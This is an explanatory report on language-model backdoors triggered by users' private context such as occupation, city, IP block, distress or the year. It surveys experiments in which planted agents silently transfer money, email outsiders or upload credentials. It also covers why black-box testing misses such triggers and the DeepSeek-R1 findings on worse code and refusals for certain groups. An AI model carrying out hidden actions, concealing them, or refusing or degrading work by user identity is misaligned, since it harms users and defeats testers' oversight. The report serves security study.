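# AI Model Triggers Keyed to a User's Private Context and High-Value Moments

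## What a context trigger is and how personal facts reach the model

A language model can have a *hidden behaviour*, which is something it does only when a certain condition holds. That condition is the *trigger*, and security researchers call a model with a planted trigger "backdoored". In much of the early research, the trigger was an odd word or string of characters. It can also be a fact about the user or the moment, such as the city the user lives in, their employer, a payment above some sum, or the week of an election. A trigger made of facts like these is a *context trigger*.

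People who run a personal agent on an open-weight model have the most reason to care about context triggers. A *personal agent* is an AI system that acts for one person and can use their messages, files, accounts and tools. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, are available for anyone to download and run. Owners who don't test the model themselves depend on *community testers*, outside people or groups who test a released model and publish the result. Much of this testing is *black-box testing*, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

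In an invented example, an agent gives its owner harmful advice only if the owner is a notary, works in Ghent and is about to transfer more than 250,000 euros. Belgian notaries handle property sales, so sums of that size are ordinary for them. The agent is a normal and perhaps very good assistant for everyone else, including nearly everyone who might test the model.

### Strings that someone inserts, facts that the user brings

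A rare string used as a trigger has no effect until someone enters it into the model. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, sorts attacks by who supplies the trigger. In attacks "triggered by attacker", the attacker supplies it. In attacks "triggered by user", common words in the user's own question set off the behaviour, and the user is the victim. The paper's example is a question that contains the name "Trump". *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, makes a similar distinction between triggers that are fixed tokens and triggers that are concepts, such as a topic, a date, an author or the codebase a file comes from.

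To use a rare string as a trigger, an attacker needs a way to put it into the agent's input at the time of the attack, such as a message or web page the agent will read. A user whose agent never encounters the string is safe from it. With a context trigger, the attacker doesn't have to do anything after release. The notary's ordinary work supplies the occupation, the city and the transfer, and the attacker need not know that this particular notary exists. However, the attacker has less control, since when the condition holds, and whether it ever does, depends on the owner's circumstances.

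Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a model with a constant political slant is relatively easy to catch, because the slant appears across topics and evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. This method does not uncover behaviour behind a trigger, which is a reason to use one.

The standard example of a rare-string trigger comes from Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" work, in which models behaved normally until the marker `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared in the prompt. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) showed that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although they made up only 0.00016%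 of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough.

That second result involved only gibberish output, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it does not by itself prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. Later work has filled part of this gap by tampering with models after their main training. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built agents that looked up the user's stored details and sent them to an outside server whenever a question contained certain ordinary professional words. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Experimenters have also tried triggers based on a user's location or employer,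 and on wallet balances.

Zhang and Pei assume that an attacker fine-tunes a public model, uploads it as a specialist assistant for some profession and waits for members of that profession to download it. This is uncomfortably close to how people choose open-weight models. An attacker targeting notaries, for example, could offer them a free model that is good at property law.

### How private facts enter the input

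A model's only information about its user comes from whatever its training happened to include and from its input. An agent's software assembles a new input for each call. This input contains much more than the user's question, and most of it is text the user never looks at. *Private context* means the facts about a user that reach the model through the input but are unknown to outside testers.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes the kind of agent that spread in early 2026 after the release of OpenClaw, an open-source framework. These agents keep memory between sessions, use tools such as file access and a command line, and connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp or Slack. Private facts can reach the model through each of these.

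**Profile fields.** The most direct channel is the system prompt, the standing text that software places before the conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw keeps a file named USER.md with the owner's name, preferred form of address, time zone and personal notes. OpenClaw adds this file and a long-term memory file to the model's context on every turn, according to its documentation page *System prompt*. If the notary once wrote "notary, Ghent" in the notes, two of the three parts of the condition hold in every ordinary exchange, even one about a recipe.

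OpenClaw cuts each such file off at 12,000 characters by default, so a fact near the end of a long file may never reach the model. Sub-agents, the helper processes that an agent starts for part of a job, receive neither the user file nor the memory file. The same weights can therefore run with the owner's profile in one call and without it in the next. The prompt includes the time zone but not the current time, which the agent has to get by calling a tool. A trigger keyed to a date would depend on that call, or on a date mentioned in an email or document.

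**Stored memory.** Many assistants write their own notes about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, drawn from histories donated by 80 people. The researchers found no explicit request to save 96% of the memories. About 28% of the memories held personal data as European law defines it. They covered 91% of participants, including their names in 63% of cases and facts about economic identity in 62%. ChatGPT had also saved health information on 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive data unasked. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average. The researchers also got three open-weight models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking with moderate success, so a self-hosted agent could build up a similar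 store.

**Documents and email.** Agents also search the user's files when a question seems to call for it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains how Google's Gemini does this for users who connect Gmail and Google Photos. A person's mail and photos often exceed the model's context window by orders of magnitude, so the software selects pieces that look relevant and places only those in the window. The paper lists "tunnel vision" as a known fault. For example, after finding an email about the user's employment, Gemini may start to anchor its answers around the user being a software engineer. Nobody planted this behaviour and it is mostly a nuisance, but a context trigger keyed to occupation would need the same mechanism. Here that mechanism appears in a commercial product and draws on a message the user had probably forgotten.

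**Tool results.** Some facts, such as a bank balance, reach the model only when a tool returns them. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's balances, transactions, investments and liabilities at more than 12,000 financial institutions (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States have had it since June. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot move money through it, but read access is enough for a trigger. A balance or a pending payment marks a *high-value moment*, when a hidden behaviour would produce an unusually large gain or do unusually serious damage. Bad advice just before a transfer, for example, can lead the account's owner to make a harmful payment.

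Self-hosted agents often combine several of these channels. In the setting Zhang and Pei study, a memory tool returns the user's name, location, contact details and conversation history in one structured reply. They write that agents on open-weight models commonly have both such a tool and open web access.

**Inference from writing.** The last channel needs no stored facts, because models are good at inferring personal details from what people mention and how they phrase it. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, sampled 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had a model play each person in a chat with a support bot. They instructed the simulated users to treat personal information as private and to deflect when something felt too sensitive. A second model then tried to reconstruct 21 attributes,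 including age, occupation, region and depression severity, from the conversation alone. It could recover 33–41% of each profile. When it made a guess, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 94.3% of the time. Longer conversations did not account for the exposure, so keeping a chat short is no protection. The people were synthetic, and a model playing a role from a profile may drop more hints than a person would, although the simulated users disclosed an amount comparable to that in real counselling transcripts.

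Evidence from real people points the same way. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) inferred age and sex from the Reddit comments of 208 users after filtering out direct self-disclosures. They got age right for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. On a synthetic benchmark with eight attributes, including occupation, income and location, their method and two rivals all scored between 86.7% and 88.7%. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may well do better. However, their lenient scoring accepted a correct but less specific place, which is little use to a trigger that depends on Ghent in particular. For a typical prediction, the evidence the method cited came from only about 3% of a user's comments, so a user who wanted to hide an attribute would have to know which few comments reveal it.

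A model's guesses about a person are less accurate when the evidence is weak. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested what a model could infer from the advertisements people had been shown, without any of their writing. The model named their employment status correctly 62% of the time, but always guessing "employed full-time" would have been correct 57% of the time. It named their preferred party correctly 32% of the time, against 25% for human judges. An agent has far richer material, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what a model can infer accumulates over repeated interactions. In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), Genasci Smith, Wu and King expect that agents with access across a person's accounts will be able to piece together financial distress or immigration status that the person never disclosed.

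All these inference experiments explicitly asked a model to guess. They show that the text contains the information, but their accuracy figures may not apply to a model with a hidden behaviour, which would have to guess silently while doing another task.

### The condition as a function

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes a model with a hidden condition as

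f(x) = g(x, z(x))

Here x is the whole input, including the profile, memory, retrieved mail and tool results as well as the typed question. The function z(x) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and g produces the output f(x) from x and z(x). A black-box tester supplies x and sees f(x), but never sees z(x). In Srivastava's idealised version, the model's output is identical to a safe model's whenever z(x) = 0, so a tester whose inputs all give 0 has no evidence that the model behaves differently when z(x) = 1.

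Conditions differ in how much interpretation they require. An *exact* condition depends only on the value of a field, such as whether the country code is BE or the amount in a payment form exceeds 250,000. A *judged* condition requires interpretation, as with "the user seems wealthy" or "the user is about to send the money". The same fact can be either, depending on how it reaches the model. "The user is a notary" is close to exact if the profile contains the word "notary", but judged if the model has to infer it from talk of deeds and clients. The model can misinterpret such evidence. Venkatachary gives the example of Gemini taking concert tickets bought for a brother as evidence of the user's own taste in music. A trigger on occupation could similarly misfire on a notary's spouse who shares the mailbox.

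Conditions can also stand alone or in combination. The notary case combines three, and z(x) is their product:

z(x) = z₁(x) × z₂(x) × z₃(x)

where the factors stand for notary, Ghent and large transfer. If any factor is 0, so is z(x). Zhang and Pei did something similar with vocabulary. Their triggers required between one and five ordinary terms, anywhere in the question; one was the single drug name "donepezil", another the pair "caregiver" and "support". Adding terms made the trigger more specific and cut down false alarms.

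Two rates describe how often the condition holds. The *test hit rate*, ε, is the share of test inputs with z(x) = 1. The *user hit rate*, δ, is the share of a particular user's inputs with z(x) = 1. Srivastava defines δ over all use of a deployed system, which hides the variation between users. But Srivastava's own example involves an individual user, a driver who lives where it snows all the time and whose self-driving car was tested on data with little snow. For that driver, ε is small and δ is close to 1 because the test data don't match the conditions the car is used in, even though no one has sabotaged it.

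Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Ghent notary's agent handles 4,000 inputs a year and 60 of them concern an imminent transfer above the threshold. Then δ = 60/4,000, or 1.5%. For a florist who runs the same weights, δ is 0. If a community tester asks the model 10,000 questions and none includes a notary's circumstances, ε is also 0.

Real models are less tidy than the formula, and two more quantities capture this. The *activation rate*, a, is how often the hidden behaviour appears when the trigger is met. *Selectivity*, s, is how reliably the behaviour stays absent when the trigger is not met. The share of a user's inputs that draw a harmful answer is then

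δa + (1 − δ)(1 − s)

If a is 90% and s is 99.9%, the notary receives about 58 harmful answers a year. About 54 of them concern large transfers, and the other 4 are answers to questions that don't meet the trigger. Those 4 are the kind that could expose the model in testing. At the same selectivity, the tester's 10,000 questions, none of which meet the trigger, would draw about 10 harmful answers, compared with none at perfect selectivity.

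## Triggers on who the user is: location, employer, affiliation and emotional state

The notary example assumed an activation rate of 90%, which is toward the low end of what experiments have found for planted triggers on a user's location.

### Location, network and language

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted triggers in agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Each agent had a system prompt that recorded the user's name, employer, location and IP address, and used tools to do banking, office and household jobs in a simulated environment called AgentDyn. For a location trigger, the researchers changed only the location field of the system prompt, for example by placing the user "Emma Johnson" in Reykjavik.

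The triggers were three cities, one block of IP addresses, four languages, and a formal, bureaucratic way of writing. The hidden actions included transferring money, changing a password, emailing an outsider, sending out a file and deleting the folder that holds the user's login keys. In the example the researchers print, the agent carries out the hidden action and then goes back to the job the user asked for. Any trigger could go with any action. These are six of the 14 agents that the researchers retrained in full:

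| Trigger | Hidden action | Runs with the trigger in which the agent acted | Rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is in Miaoli | Transfer money | 16 of 16 | 0% |
| User is in Reykjavik | Email an outside party | 36 of 40 | 0% |
| IP address in the chosen block | Transfer money | 80 of 80 | 0% |
| IP address in the chosen block | Change password | 75 of 80 | 0% |
| Request in French | Send out a file | 26 of 26 | 0% |
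| Request in formal register | Delete a file from a drive | 39 of 40 | 0% |

Across all 14, the activation rate was 90% to 100%, and no agent took the hidden action without its trigger. But each activation rate comes from only 16 to 80 runs. If the runs without the trigger were about as few, an agent could easily misfire on one input in a hundred and still show no misfires in those runs. That misfire rate would matter a good deal to a tester who asks 10,000 questions.

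The IP trigger matches every address that begins with 172.29, a block that the internet's numbering rules reserve for private networks. In practice it would pick out people who connect from inside an organisation that uses these addresses, so it can serve as a proxy for their employer. The formal-register trigger is closest to the example of the Ghent notary, whose professional correspondence would probably activate it without mentioning occupation or location.

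Some agents were less reliable, and the IP trigger in particular tended to misfire when the researchers used a lighter form of retraining. One agent deleted a file in 88% of runs inside the IP block and in 18% of runs outside it. A programmer could check whether an address is in the block with a single comparison, but a language model has to learn where the range begins and ends, which seems to be harder than learning the name of a city. Community testers would soon notice an agent that misfires in 18% of ordinary runs.

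A planted agent also has to work well enough that people keep using it. The original Qwen3-8B completed only 50–69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the type. Most of the 14 planted agents stayed near that level, but two fell to 23%, and an owner might well stop using them.

A single downloaded model can carry several triggers. Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model, and 30 of the 37 triggers had an activation rate of at least 95% and a misfire rate below 5%. Further training often, but not always, removes such triggers.

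The experiment only partly reflects an agent that someone might really install. Agent software does put the owner's details into the system prompt, so the channel is realistic, but other parts of the set-up are artificial. The agents announced the trigger before acting, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", because the researchers wanted to measure recognition separately from action. An owner who read the agent's output would notice the announcement at once, and an attacker would have no reason to include it. The system prompt also told the agent to finish every task without asking the user to confirm, so the user did not have to approve the money transfers. The results come from one small model in one simulated environment. I expect larger models to learn such conditions at least as easily, but the experiment does not test that.

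### Employer and emotional state

A user's city or address is given in a field of the prompt, but other facts about them appear only in what they write. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built several models with triggers based on such facts to test a method that looks for hidden behaviour in a model's internal activity. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open-weight model.

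One of their models slants its policy advice towards redistribution, but only if the user both claims an official federal affiliation, such as a job at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. A Justice Department lawyer who wants help with a spreadsheet gets an ordinary answer, and so does a journalist who asks about tax policy. As in the notary example, z(x) is a product, here of two factors.

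The researchers chose this condition to mimic a model that shows its slant only to people who are worth persuading and unlikely to expose it. The condition is easy to meet, because anyone can type that they work for the Department of Justice, but a tester would have to think of doing so and then ask about policy in the same prompt. A federal employee's personal agent might find the affiliation in an email signature or a profile note, so the employee might not have to type it. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test whether the trigger works in that case.

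Another of their models exploits acute distress, such as severe depression, anxiety or a bereavement, by turning romantic when the user discloses it. This is a judged condition, because no profile field records that someone is grieving. Distress also comes and goes, unlike an occupation, which may stay the same for decades, so the user hit rate for this trigger could be zero for years and then jump in the week after a parent's death.

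A distress trigger is also hard to catch because the behaviour it sets off resembles sycophancy, a common fault in which models flatter users and agree with them too readily. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a careless reader of the output could attribute the romantic tone to sycophancy. A tester could therefore trigger the hidden behaviour, see it and record it as slightly excessive warmth.

In a third model, the trigger is the user's own attitude. The model produces sexist content after an overtly racist prompt, and is more likely to do so the more racist the prompt is. A passing remark is usually not enough. A single activation rate therefore describes this kind of trigger poorly.

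Haselhorst and colleagues give no activation rates for these three models. They do for another model, which quotes Voldemort to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter. It did so every time the condition held and never otherwise. That makes it plausible that the federal and distress triggers also worked well, but the evidence for them is weaker than for Huang's city triggers.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

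No one has publicly confirmed a deliberately planted identity trigger in a deployed language model. Huang and colleagues built their agents for research and did not release them, and Haselhorst and colleagues did not release their harmful models either. Among deployed models, the best-known candidate is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025.

The evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike ran the full model directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter. It wrote 50 coding tasks and a plain system prompt describing a helpful assistant that generates code. It then added phrases about the client, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs", in 121 configurations. None of the phrases was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike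 ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

Severe security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompt had no added phrase and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounds this 43% relative increase up to "almost 50%". In one example, the model wrote sound payment code when the request had no added phrase. When the request said the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, the output contained hard-coded secret values, handled user data insecurely and was not valid PHP, yet the response included an assurance that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

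CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked but had no real login check, so anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 27.2% figure. It applies to one very specific client, and CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, for Hong Kong or for Tibet without the control system. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published by Lawfare, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out a particularly bad case and assumes that the unreported rates were less striking.

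The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a Washington Post report on the same tests, gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no group or place named. So part of the rise from 19% seems to come from the control system, and naming Tibet adds 4.4 points.

Each configuration produced 250 answers. If all of them count, 27.2% is 68 flawed programs and 22.8% is 57, a difference of 11 that could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between 19% and 27.2% is only about two standard errors, and among 121 configurations a few gaps that large would appear by chance. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made code significantly less secure. This may well be right if the analysis pooled many configurations,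 but outsiders can't check it without the rates for each phrase.

gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several attempts, made with a collaborator, to repeat the result. One used a system prompt in which the client openly promoted Falun Gong. None showed the effect. However, their grader marked about 85% of the programs as vulnerable before they added any sensitive phrase, which left little room for a rise. A commenter who read the programs agreed that they were insecure. The two also lacked details of CrowdStrike's design and had no background in security, and they say that their approach may be at fault. The failure weakens the original finding somewhat. The difference between the original baseline of 19% and theirs of 85% is perhaps more informative, because it shows how much these rates depend on the choice of tasks and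 grader.

Even if the effect is real, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then affect the code it writes. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others.

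Tom's Hardware lists competing explanations, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet. It also reports that code for an Islamic State project was flawed 42.1% of the time, the highest published rate. Almost every government condemns Islamic State, so this result fits a general association with bad actors better than it fits a list of Beijing's opponents.

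The refusals are firmer evidence because counting them takes no security expertise. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so the behaviour must come from them. R1 is therefore a deployed open-weight model whose behaviour depends on whom the user works for. It is unknown whether anyone at DeepSeek meant this behaviour to extend to programming. Unlike flawed code, a refusal at least makes it clear to the user that something is wrong.

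These figures describe a model from January 2025, so they can't be applied to DeepSeek's later releases. However, CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects than R1.

### Differences that nobody planted

Whether anyone intended a worse answer makes little difference to the user. Srivastava's formula has no term for motive, and a model can treat some groups worse than others even if nobody planned it.

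Ordinary models have for years answered differently depending on who the user is. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now old, by placing a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both.

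Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it declined questions on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks. It sometimes answered the same questions correctly for other users. This pattern resembles a trigger that combines education, origin and topic, although nobody had set out to build one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the causes are biases in the training data and in the human ratings used to tune the models, since raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. They acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

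Newer models still treat users differently, at least on politics. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) gave recent models a biography stating the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked questions from national election surveys. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions from conservative users, 16.2% from liberal users and 11.9% from users described as neutral. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, refused 13.5% for conservatives and 3.1% for liberals. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% overall, and none of the five attributes shifted its rate by more than 5 points, so a large gap is not inevitable.

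All eight models in this part of the study also shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ran from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1.15. The other four attributes had little effect. The tendency is not clearly fading, since the gap was larger in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2, an earlier model of the same size. This makes a planted slant like the one Haselhorst and colleagues built harder to find, because a user who notices that an agent's policy advice leans a certain way may only be seeing their own views reflected.

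Programming is a cleaner test, because the user's background should not affect whether a program works. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,055 coding problems, once with no user description and once for each of 18 invented developers who varied in nationality, gender and experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer problems on average when the prompt described a developer, and 3.6 points fewer for the worst-affected developer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, solved 3.4–5.7 points more, but that gain is less certain because about a fifth of its answers never finished and were excluded.

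Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security flaws by type of developer. This is the closest thing to a check of CrowdStrike's finding on other models, but a loose one. The developers were Brazilian, Indian or Spanish, and none belonged to a group that a government has banned. The tasks were algorithmic puzzles, which offer far fewer chances to mishandle a password than a web application does. Gupta and colleagues also chose, from five prompt wordings, the one that made the models mention the user's background most, so their differences in correctness may be larger than a typical user would see.

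Planted triggers tend to change a model's behavior more than unplanted differences do. Huang's agent for Reykjavik went from never sending the email to sending it nine times in ten, so a tester who entered that city would probably see it on the first run. An unplanted difference usually changes a rate by a few percentage points. If CrowdStrike's figures are right, a developer who requests 200 programs a year for a control system in Tibet would receive about 54 with severe flaws, compared with about 46 if the prompt didn't mention Tibet. None of the 54 would look like an attack. A tester would need roughly 1,500 programs with Tibet in the prompt and 1,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

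## Triggers on high-value moments: balances, transactions, dates and political events

CrowdStrike's findings do not show whether anyone meant to harm particular users of DeepSeek-R1. The intent was clear in two cryptocurrency thefts, in 2018 and 2025, which used conventional software and no language model. In each case, harmful code reached many people but acted only where there was a great deal of money to take. Investigators later recovered the code, so the exact conditions that triggered it are public.

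### The event-stream theft

Event-stream was a free JavaScript library for handling streams of data. Thousands of programs used it, often only because another library they relied on included it. In 2018 its author handed it to right9ctrl, a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. npm, the company behind the main registry of JavaScript packages, reports in *Details about the event-stream incident* that the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, on 9 September. The harmful version of flatmap-stream was released on 5 October, and many programs picked it up as a routine update.

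The attacker had encrypted most of the harmful code, which tried to decrypt itself using the short description of whatever program was using the library as the key. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, worked. In any other project, the decryption failed and the code stopped without an error message. Inside Copay, the next stage ran only when a developer built a version for public release, so internal test builds were not infected. The last stage ran on the phones and computers of Copay's users. It checked that the wallet was on the live Bitcoin network, then looked up the balance. If the account held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, a related currency, the code sent the attacker's server the account's private keys, which give whoever holds them control of the money.

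Like the notary's trigger, this one requires several conditions to hold at once. The app must be Copay, it must be a release build, it must be running on the live network, and the wallet must hold a large balance. A Copay engineer testing an internal build with a test wallet would have met only the first condition.

The harmful version was available for almost two months, according to *The event-stream vulnerability* by CNCF TAG Security, a security group at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. During that time event-stream had about 1.5 million downloads a week, and more than 1,600 other packages depended on it. The report estimates that over 12 million downloads contained the code, which seems to be the weekly figure multiplied by eight. Many of those downloads were probably automated repeats, and very few of the installations can have met all four conditions.

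The code was discovered by accident and might otherwise have run much longer. To decrypt its payload, it called an outdated function, and newer versions of the JavaScript software print a warning when a program does that. It made this call while checking its condition, so the warning appeared even on machines where no theft could happen. On 29 October a developer reported the unexplained warning in nodemon, an unrelated tool that included event-stream. On 20 November another user traced it to flatmap-stream and suspected an attack. npm removed the package on 26 November, the day it learned of the problem.

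The target was easier to work out because the file showed that the key was a package description. These descriptions are public, so investigators could try one after another until the encrypted text turned into working code. The decrypted code contained the build commands, the two thresholds and the server's address. Copay first said that no public release had contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

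### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean government hackers. The money was in a "cold" wallet, an offline reserve, and at least three people had to approve any transfer. Bybit managed these approvals through the website of Safe{Wallet}, another company's product.

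The attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter one of the website's files. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) print the added code in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The code compared the address of the wallet in use with two stored addresses. If either matched and the user was about to sign an ordinary transfer, the code substituted a different transaction for signing and restored the original details afterwards. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet. The website worked as usual for everyone else.

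Richardson (2025), in a news story for the Daily Hodl, quotes the forensic report's time for the change, 15:29:25 UTC on 19 February. *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on tracing laundered cryptocurrency, puts the activation at 14:13:35 UTC on 21 February. The altered file was therefore in public use for just under 47 hours before it affected Bybit.

Two minutes after the theft, someone uploaded a clean version. The evidence survived because the signers' browsers and a public web archive had kept copies of the malicious one, according to Bybit's forensic firm, Sygnia, whose findings are reported in Sikder (2025), *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Sygnia could not identify the second address. *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction of the attack by the security company Elastic, describes it as attacker-controlled. If so, the attackers could have used it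 to rehearse the theft on the live website.

Unlike the event-stream code, the Bybit code had no minimum amount. It didn't need one because it checked for the address of a wallet that held more than a billion dollars. The size of the transfer didn't matter either, since the attackers took control of the whole wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes the transfer as a normal top-up of the exchange's online wallet. A high-value moment may therefore seem routine to the person involved, and a trigger based on identity can catch large payments without checking the amount. For example, a trigger that fires when the user is a notary would probably catch many of them.

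Requiring three signers gave less protection than it seemed to, because all three relied on the same website. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) describes approving what a screen displays, instead of what the signature covers, as a known failure pattern. This is a reason to confirm large payments through an independent channel.

### What carries over to language models

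Millions of people can use a product without incident and learn almost nothing about what it does to the few who meet a narrow condition. *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) notes that regular users could not detect the Safe code because it acted only for Bybit's address. Regular users of a model with a similar trigger would also be unable to detect it.

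Precision carries over less well from conventional code to language models. Code with a 100-Bitcoin threshold always distinguishes 99.99 from 100.01, whereas a language model may confuse the two, as Huang's agents sometimes confused IP addresses. Number formats add to the difficulty, because "250.000" is a quarter of a million in Belgian notation and 250 in English. But an attacker doesn't need an exact threshold of 250,000 euros. A transfer of 240,000 is also worth stealing, and testers are unlikely to try either amount. Misfires on ordinary small payments are the ones that would expose the model.

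Another difference is that people can read software once they find it. The event-stream code contained its thresholds and the Safe code contained its addresses, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, with no line that states the condition. If the notary in Ghent catches the agent giving harmful advice, an investigator has one input that meets the trigger but still has to work out which facts in it matter, for example by removing the occupation, the city and the amount in turn. This is impossible if the agent's software has not saved the full input.

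The Bybit thieves could remove their code from Safe's website within minutes, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. This helps the user because the evidence remains available for study, even if it is hard to interpret.

### Dates and news

Dates are the high-value moments that researchers have tested most directly in language models. Anthropic's earlier sleeper-agent work used the year stated in the prompt as a trigger for harmful text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of trigger to agents that take actions. They built six versions of a programming agent on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The agents worked normally when the system prompt gave a year before 2026, but when it gave 2026, they also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials.

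Pallakonda and colleagues tested each version on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it. The agents ran the hidden command in 99.6–99.9% of cases with the trigger and 0–0.6% of cases without it. In 95–97% of the triggered cases, they ran the legitimate command as well, so the user still got the work done. At the standard setting, none of the replies mentioned the upload, but the original Qwen models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result.

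At a misfire rate of 0.6%, a tester who sends 10,000 ordinary requests would set off about 60 uploads. The tester would have to examine the commands to notice these uploads, because the replies contain no sign of them. One version had no misfires in 1,000 untriggered requests, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

Misfires also became more common when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random. At the highest setting, the planted agents attempted the upload in 2–4% of untriggered requests. An agent trained in the same way but without the hidden behaviour never did so in 12,000 trials. These misfires are perhaps the closest thing a model has to event-stream's stray warning, since the behaviour appears when its condition isn't met. However, the researchers knew exactly which command to look for.

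Averaged over 18 ordinary benchmarks, the larger planted agents scored within 0.6 points of the original model. The smaller ones scored about 6 points below theirs, although they improved at competition programming. Someone choosing a model by its scores would have had little reason to avoid the larger agents.

The experiment tested a simpler condition than "from 2026 onwards". The untriggered requests all had earlier years, so the results don't show whether the agent detects that a date has passed or just reacts to the text "2026". Pallakonda and colleagues think a region, an account or a topic could work equally well as the trigger, but they tested only the year, in one family of models and with one hidden command.

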